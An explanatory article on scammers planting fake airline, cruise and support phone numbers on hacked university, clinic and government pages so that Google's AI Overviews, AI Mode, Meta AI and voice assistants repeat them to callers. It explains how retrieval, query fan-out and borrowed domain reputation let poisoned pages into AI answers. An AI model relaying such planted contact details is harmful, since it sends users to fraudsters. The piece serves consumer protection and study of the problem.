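# Fake customer-service numbers in Google's AI search results

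## How a phone number gets into a search answer

Scammers have gotten their own phone numbers into Google's AI-written search answers, where the numbers appear as the customer-service lines of real companies. In late October, The Points Guy's *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (2026) reported that Michelle Couch-Friedman, the travel website's ombudsman, had found scammers' numbers in the answers when she searched for help with several airlines, the cruise line Royal Caribbean and the booking site Expedia. The numbers came from pages and files that intruders had placed on other organizations' websites, including those of universities, a clinic and a federal office. One traveler who called a number that Google displayed for Swiss International Air Lines approved a $4,500 charge, which American Express stopped. Google replied that it was still rolling out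 updates to its spam-fighting systems, according to Travel Noire's *Scammers Are Manipulating Google’s AI Search Results To Target Travelers*.

A number of this kind, which a scammer publishes under a real company's name so that search systems will repeat it, is a planted number. The people who answer it and pose as the company's staff make up a scam call center. The trade is still busy. In December 2026 Dagens PS's *5 000 samtal till falsk SAS-support* relayed a finding by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK: since September 1, phone companies had registered more than 5,000 calls to three numbers that scammers had spread on false websites and Instagram for AI answers to pick up. (That count covers every caller, however they found the number.)

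### From a typed question to a printed number

Google shows AI-written answers in two places. An AI Overview is a summary above the ordinary search results. AI Mode, which Google announced on March 5, 2025 according to Seobility's *Google AI Mode*, is a conversational search that answers with a longer AI-written text and links. Google's *AI features and your website* explains that AI Overviews appear only when Google's systems determine that a summary adds something to the ordinary results, and that often they do not appear. The two features may also use different models and techniques, so their texts and links vary. A planted number can therefore appear in one and not the other, which makes a victim's story harder to check afterwards.

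Google starts work on either answer long before anyone types a question. Its guide to how search works describes three stages. First, programs called crawlers download pages. The web has no central registry, so crawlers find pages mostly by following links from pages Google already knows about. Google then analyzes the pages and stores them in an index, a very large database. The index can also include PDFs and other documents, though Google does not index everything it finds. When someone asks a question, Google searches the index for matching pages and ranks them by quality and relevance, using hundreds of factors that can include the user's location, language and device.

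An AI answer adds another layer to that last stage. Google's ordinary ranking systems choose web pages, and the system fetches them in a step called retrieval. A language model then draws specific information from those pages to write an answer, with clickable links to pages that support it. Google calls this technique retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding, in its advice to website owners on generative AI.

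The system often runs more searches than the user asked for, which Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a user asks about a lawn full of weeds, and the model might also search for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, said on a company podcast that the system splits a complex question into parallel sub-queries, retrieves results for each and combines them into one answer, according to Search Engine Journal.

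Suppose a traveler asks how to change a flight. The system might search for the airline's change policy, for refunds, and for ways to reach a live agent. One of the pages it retrieves has the airline's name and the words "customer service" next to a telephone number. The model puts the number in a sentence, with a link to the page nearby.

A page can be that source if Google has indexed it and can show it in ordinary results with a snippet, a short extract of its text. Google's newer guide adds that the site must be included in the generative AI features in Search Console, its dashboard for site owners. None of these conditions requires the page's owner to have any connection with the company whose number it claims to list. The main barrier to a planted number is the spam filter. Google's spam policies list fake contact information for a business as an example of fraud, and Google says it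 uses automated systems to keep such pages out of its results. A planted number reaches an answer when those systems miss it.

### Three wrong numbers that look alike

A caller who reaches a stranger doesn't know why the number was wrong. The model may have invented it, it may be out of date, or someone may have planted it.

When people say that an AI "hallucinates", they usually mean that it invents something. A language model produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, and it can produce a plausible string of digits as easily as a plausible sentence. In real cases, however, it is hard to tell whether a number was invented. In June 2025, a man in the UK asked Meta's assistant for a train company's contact details and got a private individual's number, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025). A Meta spokesperson,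 quoted in the news report *To avoid admitting ignorance, Meta AI says man’s number is a company helpline*, pointed out that the number was publicly available online and that its first five digits matched those of the real helpline. Nobody outside Meta can tell whether the assistant guessed the number or copied it from its owner's business website and attached it to the wrong name. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reported that a Spanish engineer had received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months because two assistants gave out his number as that of pharmacies and shops.

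An out-of-date number was once correct. When MIT Technology Review tested chatbots with requests for personal contact details, ChatGPT returned an old number and address that came from an old government document, according to Tech Times' *AI Chatbots Can Leak Your Personal Contact Including Phone Numbers, Sensitive Data* (2026). That test concerned private people, but companies' numbers go stale too. The Swiss customer in the October investigation had first tried the number on her tickets, and it was disconnected. Google's crawlers may take anything from several days to several months to revisit a page, so an old number can linger in the index after its owner has corrected it. How fast an answer recovers depends on where the fact came from. The owner of a digital PR agency, writing in Entrepreneur's *AI Just Told a Customer Something False About Your Company. Now What?*, puts it at weeks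 for answers that draw on live retrieval and longer for facts that a model absorbed in training. (He sells this kind of repair, and he gives no measurements for the claim.)

When a scammer plants a fake number on a web page under a company's name, the model can find it and reproduce it correctly. Making the model stick closely to retrieved pages, the usual remedy for hallucination, doesn't protect against this and may even help the scammer. Observers at first attributed wrong numbers to accidental hallucination, according to Toyo Keizai's *ネットに大量にばらまかれた｢嘘の電話番号｣→AIが信じて人間が詐欺の被害に…｢LLM電話番号汚染詐欺｣巧妙な手口*. The security company Aurascape described deliberate planting in December 2025.

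The obvious way to check whether the model made up a number is to open the page that the answer cites. If the number is there, the model did not make it up, but the number could still be old or planted. Both kinds can appear on the same third-party pages, and such pages made up 59% of the cited sources in Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*. The check also fails once somebody has removed the number or deleted the page. Couch-Friedman followed one link to the website of the University of California, Merced, and found an error message, because the administrators had already deleted the page while Google continued to use its contents. An investigator with no other evidence could easily have concluded that the model hallucinated the number.

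### Search poisoning, GEO and borrowed reputation

Search poisoning means getting a search engine to rank or quote deceptive pages. It is much older than AI answers, and Google's spam policies list many varieties, such as pages full of repeated keywords and pages that show different text to search engines than to human visitors. On May 15, 2026, Google made explicit that these policies also apply to AI-written answers. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* notes that the update clarified the scope of existing rules without adding new ones.

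Generative engine optimization, or GEO, is the practice of writing and placing web content so that AI answers will use it. It can be honest. An airline that puts its current phone number in plain text on its contact page, where a crawler can read it, is doing a form of GEO, and Google advises site owners to make important content available as text. In its guide, Google treats GEO as ordinary search engine optimization and says site owners can ignore many of the tactics sold under the newer name.

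The most important trick for planting numbers is what Google calls seeking inauthentic "mentions", which means arranging for a name or claim to appear around the web so that AI answers will pick it up. Google says that this "isn't as helpful as it might seem", because its ranking systems favor good content and other systems block spam. The guide gives no figures to support this. It may well be true for a company that wants to be recommended as the best of its kind, because it competes with a great deal of genuine writing. But few pages discuss an airline's after-hours rebooking line, so a handful of false ones may face little competition, and the October findings show that at least some of them got past Google's systems.

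These pages also benefited from the reputation of the websites that hosted them. A search engine has little information about a new page, because hardly anyone has linked to it and it has no record of its own. Google's policies say that the company generally presumes individual pages, including new ones, match the overall quality of the other pages on the same domain. That is sensible for a university's new course catalogue, but it goes wrong when an outsider writes the page. A file about airline refunds then starts out with a standing that the university earned through decades of research and teaching.

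Couch-Friedman writes that scammers prefer .edu and .gov addresses because Google's algorithm tends to give them more authority. The presumption in Google's policies is based on the domain's quality, whatever its ending, which would explain why a fertility clinic's site was also useful to the scammers.

*What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (Google, 2024) announced a rule against "site reputation abuse", which covers outside material that appears on a site mainly to exploit the site's ranking. The typical offender is a publisher that rents out space, such as an educational site with a page of sponsored payday-loan reviews. Google has a separate policy on hacked content for compromised sites, which are genuine websites where outsiders have placed files without the owner's consent. It warns that the site's existing pages may show no sign of the intrusion.

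### Fake support lines before AI answers

Scammers were using search engines to advertise false support lines long before Google introduced AI Overviews. The simplest method was to buy an ad, and it still works. In September 2025, people in Britain who searched for terms such as "call Three" saw ads for false helplines of the mobile network Three, as Which?'s *Scammers are hiding behind Google's ‘click-to-call’ ads* reported. On a phone, one tap on such an ad starts the call. Google had verified the advertisers, but Andy Cooney of the security firm Marcode told the consumer organization that this proves only that the account belongs to a real company, not that the company has any link to the brand in the ad. A traveler lost more than $12,000 in a similar way after clicking a sponsored result for Lufthansa, according to ConsumerAffairs' *This simple travel scam cost one traveler $12,000*.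 Scammers have to pay for these ads, which carry a "sponsored" label that pages planted in the unpaid results lack.

The first systematic measurements come from research on technical-support scams, in which a fake helpline offers to repair a computer that has nothing wrong with it. For *Dial One for Scam*, Miramirkhani, Starov and Nikiforakis (2016) built a crawler called ROBOVIC ("robotic victim"). Every day it visited 10,000 possible misspellings of popular web addresses, and later in the study it also visited 3,000 links a day from services that show an ad before forwarding the visitor. Both often lead to disreputable advertising networks. In 250 days, ROBOVIC found 8,698 scam domains and 1,581 scam phone numbers.

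The researchers also called 60 of the scammers and let them into a disposable virtual computer. The scammers took 17 minutes on average to name a price, which was about $291. Twenty volunteers then called ten of the numbers at the same time, and on average 11 of the volunteers reached a person, which suggests organized call centers rather than lone operators. Looking a number up beforehand would seldom have helped, because only 27% of the numbers appeared on the websites and phone apps that collect complaints.

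ROBOVIC flagged a page only if it produced pop-up warnings, so it collected pages that announce a virus and block the visitor from leaving. This limited it to scams that people come across by accident. It did not cover people who searched Google for a printer company's support number.

For *By Hook or by Crook* (2017), Srinivasan, Alam and colleagues derived 2,600 search phrases from the text of 500 known scam sites. They submitted the phrases daily to five search engines, including Google, Bing and Yahoo, for about eight months split between two periods in 2016 and 2017. For each phrase, they kept up to 100 ordinary results and every ad. They found 9,221 scam domains and 3,365 telephone numbers.

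The searches led to 3,996 of the domains. The researchers found the other 5,225 by looking for scam pages on the same network addresses, so those show the size of the operations more than what a searcher would have encountered. Scam pages accounted for 54% of the distinct web addresses in the ordinary results but only 17.5% of the domains, because some domains supplied many addresses. For ads, the figures were 72% and 43%. The search phrases came from the scammers' own vocabulary, so none of these figures is an estimate for searches in general.

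Two of their findings bear on AI answers. Many of the scam pages were what the researchers called passive. They looked like professional support pages, with seals, brand images and a number to call, and had no alarms or pop-ups. These pages lasted a median of about 100 days, against about nine for the scare pages, presumably because nobody could tell they were fraudulent without calling. The researchers also found that rarer search phrases tended to return more scam pages than popular ones. Query fan-out generates narrow, specific searches on the user's behalf, so it could in principle lead from an ordinary question to these rarer, less contested searches. This is only an inference, and testing it would require a log of the sub-queries.

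When Srinivasan and colleagues compared three months of their data with ROBOVIC's for the same period, they found no domains in common and only five of ROBOVIC's 882 numbers. Their own method could also miss scams on reputable sites, because they removed high-reputation domains before classifying anything, to avoid accusing legitimate businesses. They recognized that scammers might plant a support page on such a site, but called this unlikely and left it for future work. The filter would have removed pages like the one Couch-Friedman found in 2026, a file planted on a well-known university's website.

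### What an AI answer changes

An ordinary results page gives the searcher several sources, usually including the company's own site, and the web address under each helps show whether it is genuine. An AI answer may give only one number. In the October searches, AI Mode displayed a single number for Expedia's 24-hour support, and it was false. For Royal Caribbean, it displayed the real number alongside the scammers', but in the same typeface and with little to show which was real.

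The model also rewords the scammer's claims. A reader might doubt them on the scammer's own page, but the search answer presents them in Google's even tone. One answer about Swiss labeled a planted number the airline's "Primary US escalation line" and advised the caller to ask for a tier-two agent, details that sound like inside knowledge.

Callers no longer need to open the page a number came from. AI Overviews link to their sources, but Silverchair's *Googles AI Mode* (2025) cites a user study as evidence that people do not click on the links. This evidence is second-hand and concerns searches of all kinds, though it fits what victims report. The Swiss customer, for example, could not name the website her number had come from. Scammers also have less work to do, because the page no longer has to look convincing to a human visitor, as the passive pages of 2017 did with their seals and logos.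 The file behind the false Royal Caribbean number was a PDF stuffed with keywords, and Couch-Friedman thought that anyone who opened it would have seen at once that it was spam.

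## The October 2026 investigation of travel searches

Michelle Couch-Friedman, a consumer advocate who helps travelers in trouble, published her findings in The Points Guy's *The surprising new way scammers are fooling Google and cheating travelers* on October 27, 2026. She began investigating when one of these travelers asked her why Google was displaying wrong phone numbers for an airline.

### Marcia Hannon's call

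In July 2026, Marcia Hannon was trying to rebook a trip from Boston to Geneva via Zurich for herself and five other travelers, all in their 70s and 80s. Swiss International Air Lines had changed one of the flights, and the new connection was too tight for them. The number on their tickets no longer worked. The chat window on the airline's website showed 47 people ahead of her, and after more than an hour her place in the queue had not changed. She found no other contact details, so she searched Google and called the number it displayed.

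Someone answered immediately. MojaNorwegia's *Fake airline hotlines* repeats advice to be wary of a quick answer, because a genuine hotline usually greets callers with a recording and puts them in a queue. But a caller who has just spent an hour in a queue is more likely to be relieved by a quick answer than suspicious of it.

The man on the line told Hannon that he would change the tickets and refund the old ones if she signed a credit card authorization form. The form soon arrived in an email that had the Swiss logo and seemed to come from the airline. She signed it and sent it straight back. Moments later, American Express notified her that a merchant called Whop had billed her card $4,500. She later learned that Whop is a digital marketplace with no connection to Swiss.

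The amount alone might not have alarmed Hannon, because she was expecting new tickets for six people and $750 each is a believable price for a transatlantic flight. The merchant's name was harder to explain. She hung up and reported the fraud to American Express, which had already flagged the charge as suspicious and declined it, although she had approved it. The company did so before processing the payment, according to Travel Noire (2026).

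### The two searches for Swiss

Hannon remembered only that Google had presented the number as the airline's, so Couch-Friedman ran her own searches, starting with "Swiss Air". AI Mode responded with a long text, pieced together from around the web, that prominently featured several scam call centers. It advised travelers to call one of them and ask for a "tier-two claims agent". The source it linked to was the University of California, Merced, page that administrators had already deleted.

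Her second query was "Swiss flight irregularities". This time AI Mode gave the number of the supposed "escalation line" as a way to "bypass front-line gate blocks", with instructions to ask for a tier-two agent or a supervisor. The link led to a fertility clinic's website. Intruders had filled the site with keyword-stuffed articles, which the clinic's staff had since found and removed.

In both cases, the cited page was gone by the time Couch-Friedman clicked on it, so she could not see the number there. The numbers are still very unlikely to be hallucinations, because a made-up ten-digit number might reach a private person or a dead line, but it would hardly ever reach someone waiting to impersonate Swiss. Couch-Friedman writes that the first number belonged to a scam call center and that anyone who calls the second will get a scammer, though she does not describe the calls or other checks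 behind these claims. It is less certain which page supplied each number, because AI Mode combines several sources and may link to the wrong one.

Two answers mentioned a "tier-two" agent, although they cited unrelated websites, a university's and a clinic's. One group may have written both sets of pages, or scammers may copy each other's text.

The plain query "Swiss Air" produced a planted number, as did the query with "irregularities," the airline industry's word for delays and cancellations. Few passengers would type that word, and Srinivasan and colleagues had found in 2017 that rarer search phrases tended to return more scam pages, so a bad result might be expected for that query.

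At least one other person has reported a false helpline for the same airline, Swiss. In a complaint to the Better Business Bureau (BBB) Scam Tracker, a consumer wrote that Google's AI assistant on an Apple device had supplied the number, and that the person who answered had obtained some personal information. The account is unverified, since the tracker publishes what consumers submit, but the consumer had no evident part in Couch-Friedman's investigation.

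### Refund questions and Rutgers University

Other travelers had been contacting Couch-Friedman after calling fake airline numbers from search results, and she widened her search. She asked Google dozens of questions, such as "How to get a refund from American Airlines" and "How to change my United Airlines flight". Rutgers University, in New Jersey, was among the top results for nearly all of them.

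The results were PDF files on various parts of the university's website. They appeared in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the ordinary search results. Google's ranking systems had therefore rated the files as good answers to questions about airlines, independently of anything a language model did with them. A user who distrusted the AI Overview and scrolled past it could have found the same files further down, although the university's address might have looked out of place there.

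Couch-Friedman could open the files from Google's links but could not find them by starting from the Rutgers website. Either the intruders had left them out of the site's menus and links, or the server showed them only to visitors who arrived from Google. In either case, employees browsing their own site would see nothing wrong. According to AARP, the organization for older Americans, she had previously found that scam rings set up message boards on government websites, and that people could see these boards only from search results.

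This may explain why the university's public relations department was skeptical when she first contacted it. She sent the files' web addresses as proof. The IT department then checked the administrative side of the affected pages, found the files and began deleting them. By her account, the intruders had uploaded hundreds of "articles", many of which made little sense.

A similar intrusion occurred at Stanford in the spring. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford subdomains targeted by black-hat SEO attacks* (2026) reported that hijacked university pages were sending visitors to a site that sold weight-loss pills, and that a Gemini summary in Google had listed the pages as official Stanford websites. The university took the pages down after the student newspaper alerted it. Kimberly Ruth, a doctoral student in computer security at Stanford, explained that research groups want to set up websites without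 going through many approval steps, which makes a university's web presence hard to police. Nurullah Demir, a visiting researcher, recommended that the university monitor which of its pages appear in search indexes. Such a check at Rutgers would probably have revealed many documents about airline refunds.

Deleting a file from a website doesn't delete what Google has stored about it. Couch-Friedman writes that traces of the Rutgers files would take days, and in some cases weeks, to disappear. She gives the same range for hacked pages in general, unless someone reports the result to Google. This is an estimate based on the many cases she has watched, without dates for any single page, but it is consistent with how slowly Google's crawlers return to some pages. During that time, Google still displays the number, but readers can't check it against the deleted page.

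### Royal Caribbean and Expedia

In October Couch-Friedman searched for "Royal Caribbean change cruise help". AI Mode displayed the cruise line's real number and one for a scam call center. The scam number came from the website of the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a US federal office.

Royal Caribbean is her best-documented example because the planted file was still there. She could follow an ordinary question through Google's answer to the site and the keyword-laden PDF that supplied the number. For Swiss, she had an answer but no surviving page. For Rutgers, the university found the files, but she does not match a particular file to a particular number in an answer.

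The Royal Caribbean answer also shows that AI Mode can give a fake number even when Google's systems have found the real one. A person comparing the cruise line's contact page with a PDF on a health office's website would easily see which to trust. Nothing in the answer suggests that AI Mode compared the two sources or treated the conflicting numbers as a warning sign.

Couch-Friedman said her most disturbing test was probably the Expedia search, in which AI Mode gave only the scammers' number. Travel Noire reported that the number came from spam hosted on Google.com. Google lets the public create pages on parts of its domain through services such as Google Sites, so whoever planted the number may not have needed to hack anything. If so, hacked websites are only part of the problem. Google also can't blame a university's or a clinic's poor security for a page on its own servers.

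### Google's reply

Google replied that its spam-fighting systems detect and remove spam and that it continues to update them. It also encouraged users to report suspicious results. In Travel Noire's account of the reply, Google did not estimate how many people saw the false numbers or explain how one came from its own domain.

Google completed one such update, the September 2026 spam update, in October, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026). Couch-Friedman ran the Royal Caribbean search that month. Without the exact day of the search, it is impossible to say whether the planted file appeared in the answer despite the completed update or shortly before Google finished it.

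Asking users to report false numbers is of limited use because people must recognize a number as false before they can report it. Many will realize it only after calling, as Hannon did when the charge came through.

### Where Hannon's number came from

The later searches show that an AI answer about Swiss can include a number planted on a compromised site, but they do not establish that this happened with Hannon's number. Couch-Friedman writes only that Hannon dialed the number Google displayed. It could have come from an AI Overview, AI Mode, an ordinary result or, as in the Lufthansa case, an ad.

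It is reasonable to guess that Hannon took the phone number from an AI Overview, since they now appear on more than 80% of Google searches, according to Search Engine Roundtable. But that figure is from the autumn and covers searches of every kind, and even if an AI Overview appeared, Hannon may not have taken the number from it.

Couch-Friedman could have compared the number Hannon called, which a phone normally records, with the numbers that AI Mode gave for Swiss. A match would have linked Hannon's call to the same scammers, though it still wouldn't have shown that Hannon got the number from the same Google feature. She mentions no such comparison in her account of the Swiss searches.

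Some later coverage overlooks this gap. Dagens PS, a Swedish outlet, reported that the American traveler had used a number from AI Mode, which goes further than Couch-Friedman's own description of the call. Its report is therefore not enough to count Hannon as a confirmed victim of an AI answer.

### How common, and how costly

Couch-Friedman was looking for false numbers, and she chose her queries after victims had come to her. She does not report how many of her dozens of questions produced a planted number, so readers can't calculate an error rate. Her impression that Google is getting worse at detecting fraudsters is based on the cases that reach her, and those would increase as her column became better known, even if the number of scams stayed the same. But her queries about refunds and flight changes were ones real passengers type every day, which makes the findings more worrying than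 if she had needed a contrived question to get a false number.

AI answers also change from one attempt to the next. IBTimes UK's *Trump Boasted Google 'Kisses My Ass'* recounts that in late October, Ars Technica asked AI Mode who had won the 2020 US presidential election, and AI Mode pointed to government records without naming the winner. Repeating the question sometimes produced the right answer, and connections through Taiwan, Russia, France and Canada got more direct answers than American ones. Google called this a technical problem and said it was working on a fix, so this example may exaggerate how much answers normally vary. Still, a false number that Couch-Friedman saw once might have appeared to thousands of other people or to almost nobody. If Google ran the Expedia query today and got the right number, that would not prove her wrong. To learn how often the false number appeared,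 someone would have had to repeat the query many times, from several places, while the spam page was still in the index.

The report offers less evidence about financial losses. Its one detailed case ended without a loss because American Express intervened. Couch-Friedman writes that she regularly works with travelers who have lost thousands of dollars after calling a false number that Google recommended, and that banks refund such charges less often than they used to, but she gives no total for either. In an earlier column for The Points Guy, she described several airline passengers who had each lost thousands to scam call centers. People can also reach those call centers through ads and ordinary search results, so these losses may not all have come from AI answers.

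NRK's investigation in Norway comes closer to showing both how many calls were made and that a caller lost money. MojaNorwegia reports that the three fake airline lines received more than 5,000 calls, over 900 of which lasted longer than ten minutes. Calls that long suggest that the callers believed the story, though they don't prove that anyone paid. One traveler, Carl Petter Benestad, did pay after searching for customer service at the Scandinavian airline SAS, which had canceled his flight. He spent 37 minutes on the phone with "Edward" and made three payments. Two went to SAS, and the third, of 9,906 Norwegian kroner, went to the scammers.

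In the version of the scam that Couch-Friedman had described in Fodor's *This Airline Scam Is All Over Google Right Now*, by contrast, the fake agent gives the victim a fake reservation number. If some of the money reaches the airline, a victim may get a working ticket and take longer to notice the theft. Neither SAS nor its competitor Norwegian would tell NRK how many of their customers had fallen for the fake numbers.

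## Earlier victims and calls placed by voice assistants

Unlike Marcia Hannon, who saw a number on a screen before she dialed it, some people have reached scam call centers by asking a phone or smart speaker to make the call. Consumer groups were warning about this years before Google introduced AI Overviews.

### The warnings of 2019 and 2023

In 2019 the Better Business Bureau (BBB) advised people not to ask voice assistants to find and call companies' numbers. In one case, a woman wanted to change her seat on a flight, according to Good Morning America's *Beware of asking your smart device to look up a phone number*. The person who answered claimed that the airline was running a promotion and asked her for $400 in prepaid gift cards. Naked Security's *Scammers use bogus search results to fool voice assistants* says that she paid, but the BBB's text, reprinted in MyCalgary's *Use Caution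 When Asking for Auto Dial from Your Smart Device*, says only that the scammer tried to trick her. In another case, a man asked Apple's Siri to call support for his printer. The scammer who answered tried to send him to a website that would infect his computer, according to Android Central's *Scam artists could be hijacking your calls*.

The BBB said that scammers often bought ads to appear at the top of the search results. Google told ABC News that it removes fake numbers when people report them, and Apple declined to comment. Naked Security pointed out that the scammers can soon come back with new accounts.

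The BBB warned people again in October 2023, citing new cases, as The Star's *Use smartphones, devices to look up, call phone numbers?* (2023) reported. One customer used Siri to look up United Airlines and reached a man who offered to cancel a flight for a $125 fee. The customer realized the mistake the next day. The impostors promised a refund only after a threat to call the police, and the customer was still waiting for it, according to Greenwich Free Press' *BBB Warns*. Another consumer used voice search to get help with a Roku streaming device and paid an $80 "activation fee" that doesn't exist. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, repeated the warning in *AG Nessel Amplifies BBB Warning About Using Smartphones, Devices to Look Up* (2023), which reports no Michigan victims.

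A similar story about Delta Air Lines dates from August 2023 or earlier. Leff's *Siri Dials Fake Delta Air Lines Call Center, Costs Passenger $125* retells the account of a woman who had trouble checking in online and told Siri to call Delta customer service. The fake agent said that the name on her reservation didn't match the name on record. She had once traveled under her maiden name, so she believed him and gave him her American Express number for a $125 correction. When the name on her booking didn't change, she called Delta's real number, waited an hour, and learned that nothing had been wrong with the reservation. She called the fake number again to get her money back, but the scammers had blocked her. One reader commented that Siri had dialed a fake American Airlines number for him.

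The United caller and the Delta caller each paid $125. The same call center may have charged both a standard fee, but nobody seems to have compared the two phone numbers.

### How an assistant chooses a number and dials it

Published descriptions of how assistants find a company's number give little detail. Android Central writes that the assistant searches the web for it, and Naked Security says that assistants depend on search engines for reliable results. The Michigan notice says that the assistant picks the fake number because it is at the top of the results. If so, a scammer only needs to get a fake number to the top of the results for the assistant to pick it.

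Siri has at least one other source of business details. In January 2023, Apple (2023) introduced Business Connect, a free tool that lets companies claim their "place cards", the entries that display a business's details in Apple Maps, Siri and other apps. At first the cards described physical locations, so they were poorly suited to an airline's national reservations line. Apple later opened the tool to verified businesses without a storefront, according to Cult of Mac. A scammer would find it harder to get past this verification than to climb a search ranking, but it only helps if the company has claimed its card and Siri uses it. The BBB published the United case nine months after Apple launched the tool. None of the reports about Siri traces the false number to a place card, an ad or a web page.

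Google's own database of business listings, which supplies phone numbers to Search and Maps, can also be tampered with. Ovide (2024), in *Don't trust Google for customer service numbers. It might be a scam*, describes a test by Mike Blumenthal, an analyst of local search, and several collaborators. They submitted changes to the phone number of a laptop-repair listing that Blumenthal controlled, and Google displayed the bogus number on the third try. The BBB's warnings do not establish whether Google's assistant takes numbers from this database, web results or both, or where Amazon's Alexa gets its numbers.

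Wherever a wrong number comes from, callers have fewer chances to notice it when they use a voice assistant. Naked Security observed that someone who speaks to an assistant usually gets one result, with no suspicious address to notice and nothing to compare it with. The device then dials the number, so the caller skips the step of reading and entering it, when they could easily check it against a ticket or the back of a bank card. A phone may display the number during the call, but few people know their airline's number by heart.

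Calls placed by voice assistants are also harder to investigate afterwards, because the phone records the number it called but not necessarily where the assistant found it.

These scams needed only a search ranking and a device that relied on it, not generative AI. The 2019 cases came before Google's AI Overviews, and the 2023 cases came three years before Apple rebuilt Siri around language models.

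### Meta AI and the Facebook helpline

The earliest well-documented case involving a chatbot is from Canada. In April 2024 Dave Gaudreau, a former member of Manitoba's legislature, got a new phone and had trouble moving his Facebook account to it. His wife searched online and found what looked like a Facebook support number, according to CBC's *Winnipeg man caught in scam* (2024). Gaudreau checked the number with Meta AI, the assistant built into Facebook Messenger. It replied that this was "indeed a legitimate Facebook support number" and that Meta listed it as a contact. Meta says it has no general public phone number for customer service.

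The woman who answered asked for his username, email address and phone number, then opened his Facebook account. She told him that hackers were watching every keystroke and that she could clear them out if he installed an app giving her access to his phone. heise online's *Meta AI directs Facebook users to fraudsters* reports that the scammers used his PayPal account to buy a $500 Apple gift card and tried to buy bitcoin with his credit card. His bank blocked the bitcoin purchase. His wife became suspicious, and he hung up. PayPal later refunded the $500, so he apparently recovered the hundreds of dollars that CBC wrote he had been scammed out of.

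The line was almost certainly fraudulent. According to University of Manitoba's *CBC Manitoba* (2024), CBC called it and reached someone posing as Facebook support, and the Winnipeg police told CBC they were investigating.

It is less clear why Meta AI said the number was Facebook's. Willison (2024), in *Man caught in scam*, called the answer "a total hallucination". That may be right, since the question suggested its own answer and a language model can easily produce an answer that matches such a suggestion. But scammers had already published the number online as Facebook's, so the model could also have retrieved and repeated their claim. Meta told CBC that it could not verify the false information.

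Either way, the couple found the planted number through an ordinary search, and the chatbot removed Gaudreau's doubts about it. Willison argues that disclaimers, however many, would not prevent this kind of misunderstanding. Gaudreau reasonably trusted the answer because he expected Meta's own assistant, in Meta's own app, to know the company's phone number.

In 2017, a scam phone line was already the top Google result for "Facebook customer service", a phrase Americans searched about 27,000 times a month, according to NPR (2017).

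### Alex Rivlin's shuttle booking

In a case that emerged in August 2025, Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas, said he got a fake customer-service number from an AI Overview. He needed a shuttle in Venice to catch a Royal Caribbean ship and couldn't find a phone number in the cruise line's app, so he searched Google, according to The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025). His search was "royal caribbean customer service phone number 24 hours usa", according to Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray*.

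The impostor knew what the shuttles cost and where they picked up passengers. When Rivlin questioned some fees and gratuities, the impostor explained them persuasively and offered to waive the shuttle fees. Rivlin agreed to pay $768 and gave his card details. An unfamiliar company name on the charge made him suspicious, and when two bogus charges arrived the next day, he canceled the card.

Later retellings confuse the amounts. The AI Incident Database's *Alex Rivlin* says that Rivlin incurred $768 in fraudulent charges. According to the Post, he agreed to pay $768 on the phone, and the two bogus charges were additional. The Post says the charges were reversed but doesn't make clear whether this includes the $768. Rivlin wrote on Facebook that he had spotted the fraud "just in time", so he may have lost nothing, and he probably lost no more than the $768.

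The evidence about the number is better than in Hannon's case. Blumenthal, who had seen Rivlin's Facebook video, alerted the Post's reporter, and they found that both Google and ChatGPT gave the number Rivlin had called as the customer-service line of other cruise companies, including Disney and Princess. This shows that scammers had planted the number widely enough to reach two companies' systems. Rivlin's account is still the only evidence that the number appeared in an AI Overview for his own search.

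Google replied that its AI Overviews and search results were effective for common types of searches and that it was working on improvements for "rarer queries like these". Rivlin's wording may well be rare, but wanting to reach a cruise line at any hour is not unusual. More than a year later, The Points Guy found another false Royal Caribbean number with a different, ordinary query. OpenAI said many of the pages behind ChatGPT's answer seemed to have disappeared, and that its information can take time to update.

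### Swiggy and the Reddit reports

Rivlin's story drew attention to earlier complaints on Reddit. One user had asked Google how to fix a misspelled name on a Southwest Airlines ticket and got a scam number in the AI Overview, according to Android Authority's *Think twice about using numbers supplied by Google's AI Overviews* (2025). The user warned that the people answering try to charge hundreds of dollars for the change, much as the fake Delta agent had charged for a name correction. Another user reported a similar experience with British Airways and said Google's answer was correct three months after the complaint. The posts are unverified, and neither user describes losing money.

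Another post was about Swiggy, an Indian delivery company. A customer with a missing grocery order searched for "Swiggy customer care number" and called the number that came up. The supposed agent asked the customer to share their phone screen and accept a request through UPI, India's instant payment system. Accepting such a request sends money to whoever made it, and a shared screen can reveal passwords and codes. Android Central, which takes the story from Digital Trends, treats it as a near miss.

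Tech Edition (2025) presents this customer's case as separate from that of a 65-year-old man who lost more than $3,000 after searching for "Swiggy call centre", though the two are easy to confuse. It reports that the man searched on Google, but that doesn't show that an AI Overview gave him the number.

Swiggy says it has no customer-care phone lines, and Facebook's situation is much the same. Any page that lists a helpline for either company is therefore mistaken or fraudulent. The system would have to answer that the number doesn't exist, which is harder when it has retrieved a page that lists one.

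### Siri in the fall of 2026

Two reports from 2026 concern Siri and banking. *Asked Siri to call your bank?* (Knutsson, 2026) describes an 82-year-old woman who asked Siri to call American Express and got a bogus number. The scammers nearly drained $100,000 from her Bank of America account.

On October 26, The White Hatter, which teaches online safety in Canada, reported in *When Your Voice Assistant Calls a Scammer* (2026) that over the weekend it had helped someone whom Siri had connected to a scammer instead of a bank. It blamed criminals who manipulate search results and AI-powered assistants, but its summary of the case does not name the bank or give a sum of money.

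Apple replaced Siri between the two reports. The new version arrived with iOS 27 on September 14, according to AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026). MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026) reports that Apple describes it as entirely new. Apple developed Siri's new abilities with Google, using its Gemini models, and the only iPhones that run the new version are the iPhone 15 Pro and later models, according to РБК-Україна's *Apple назвала дату релізу iOS 27*.

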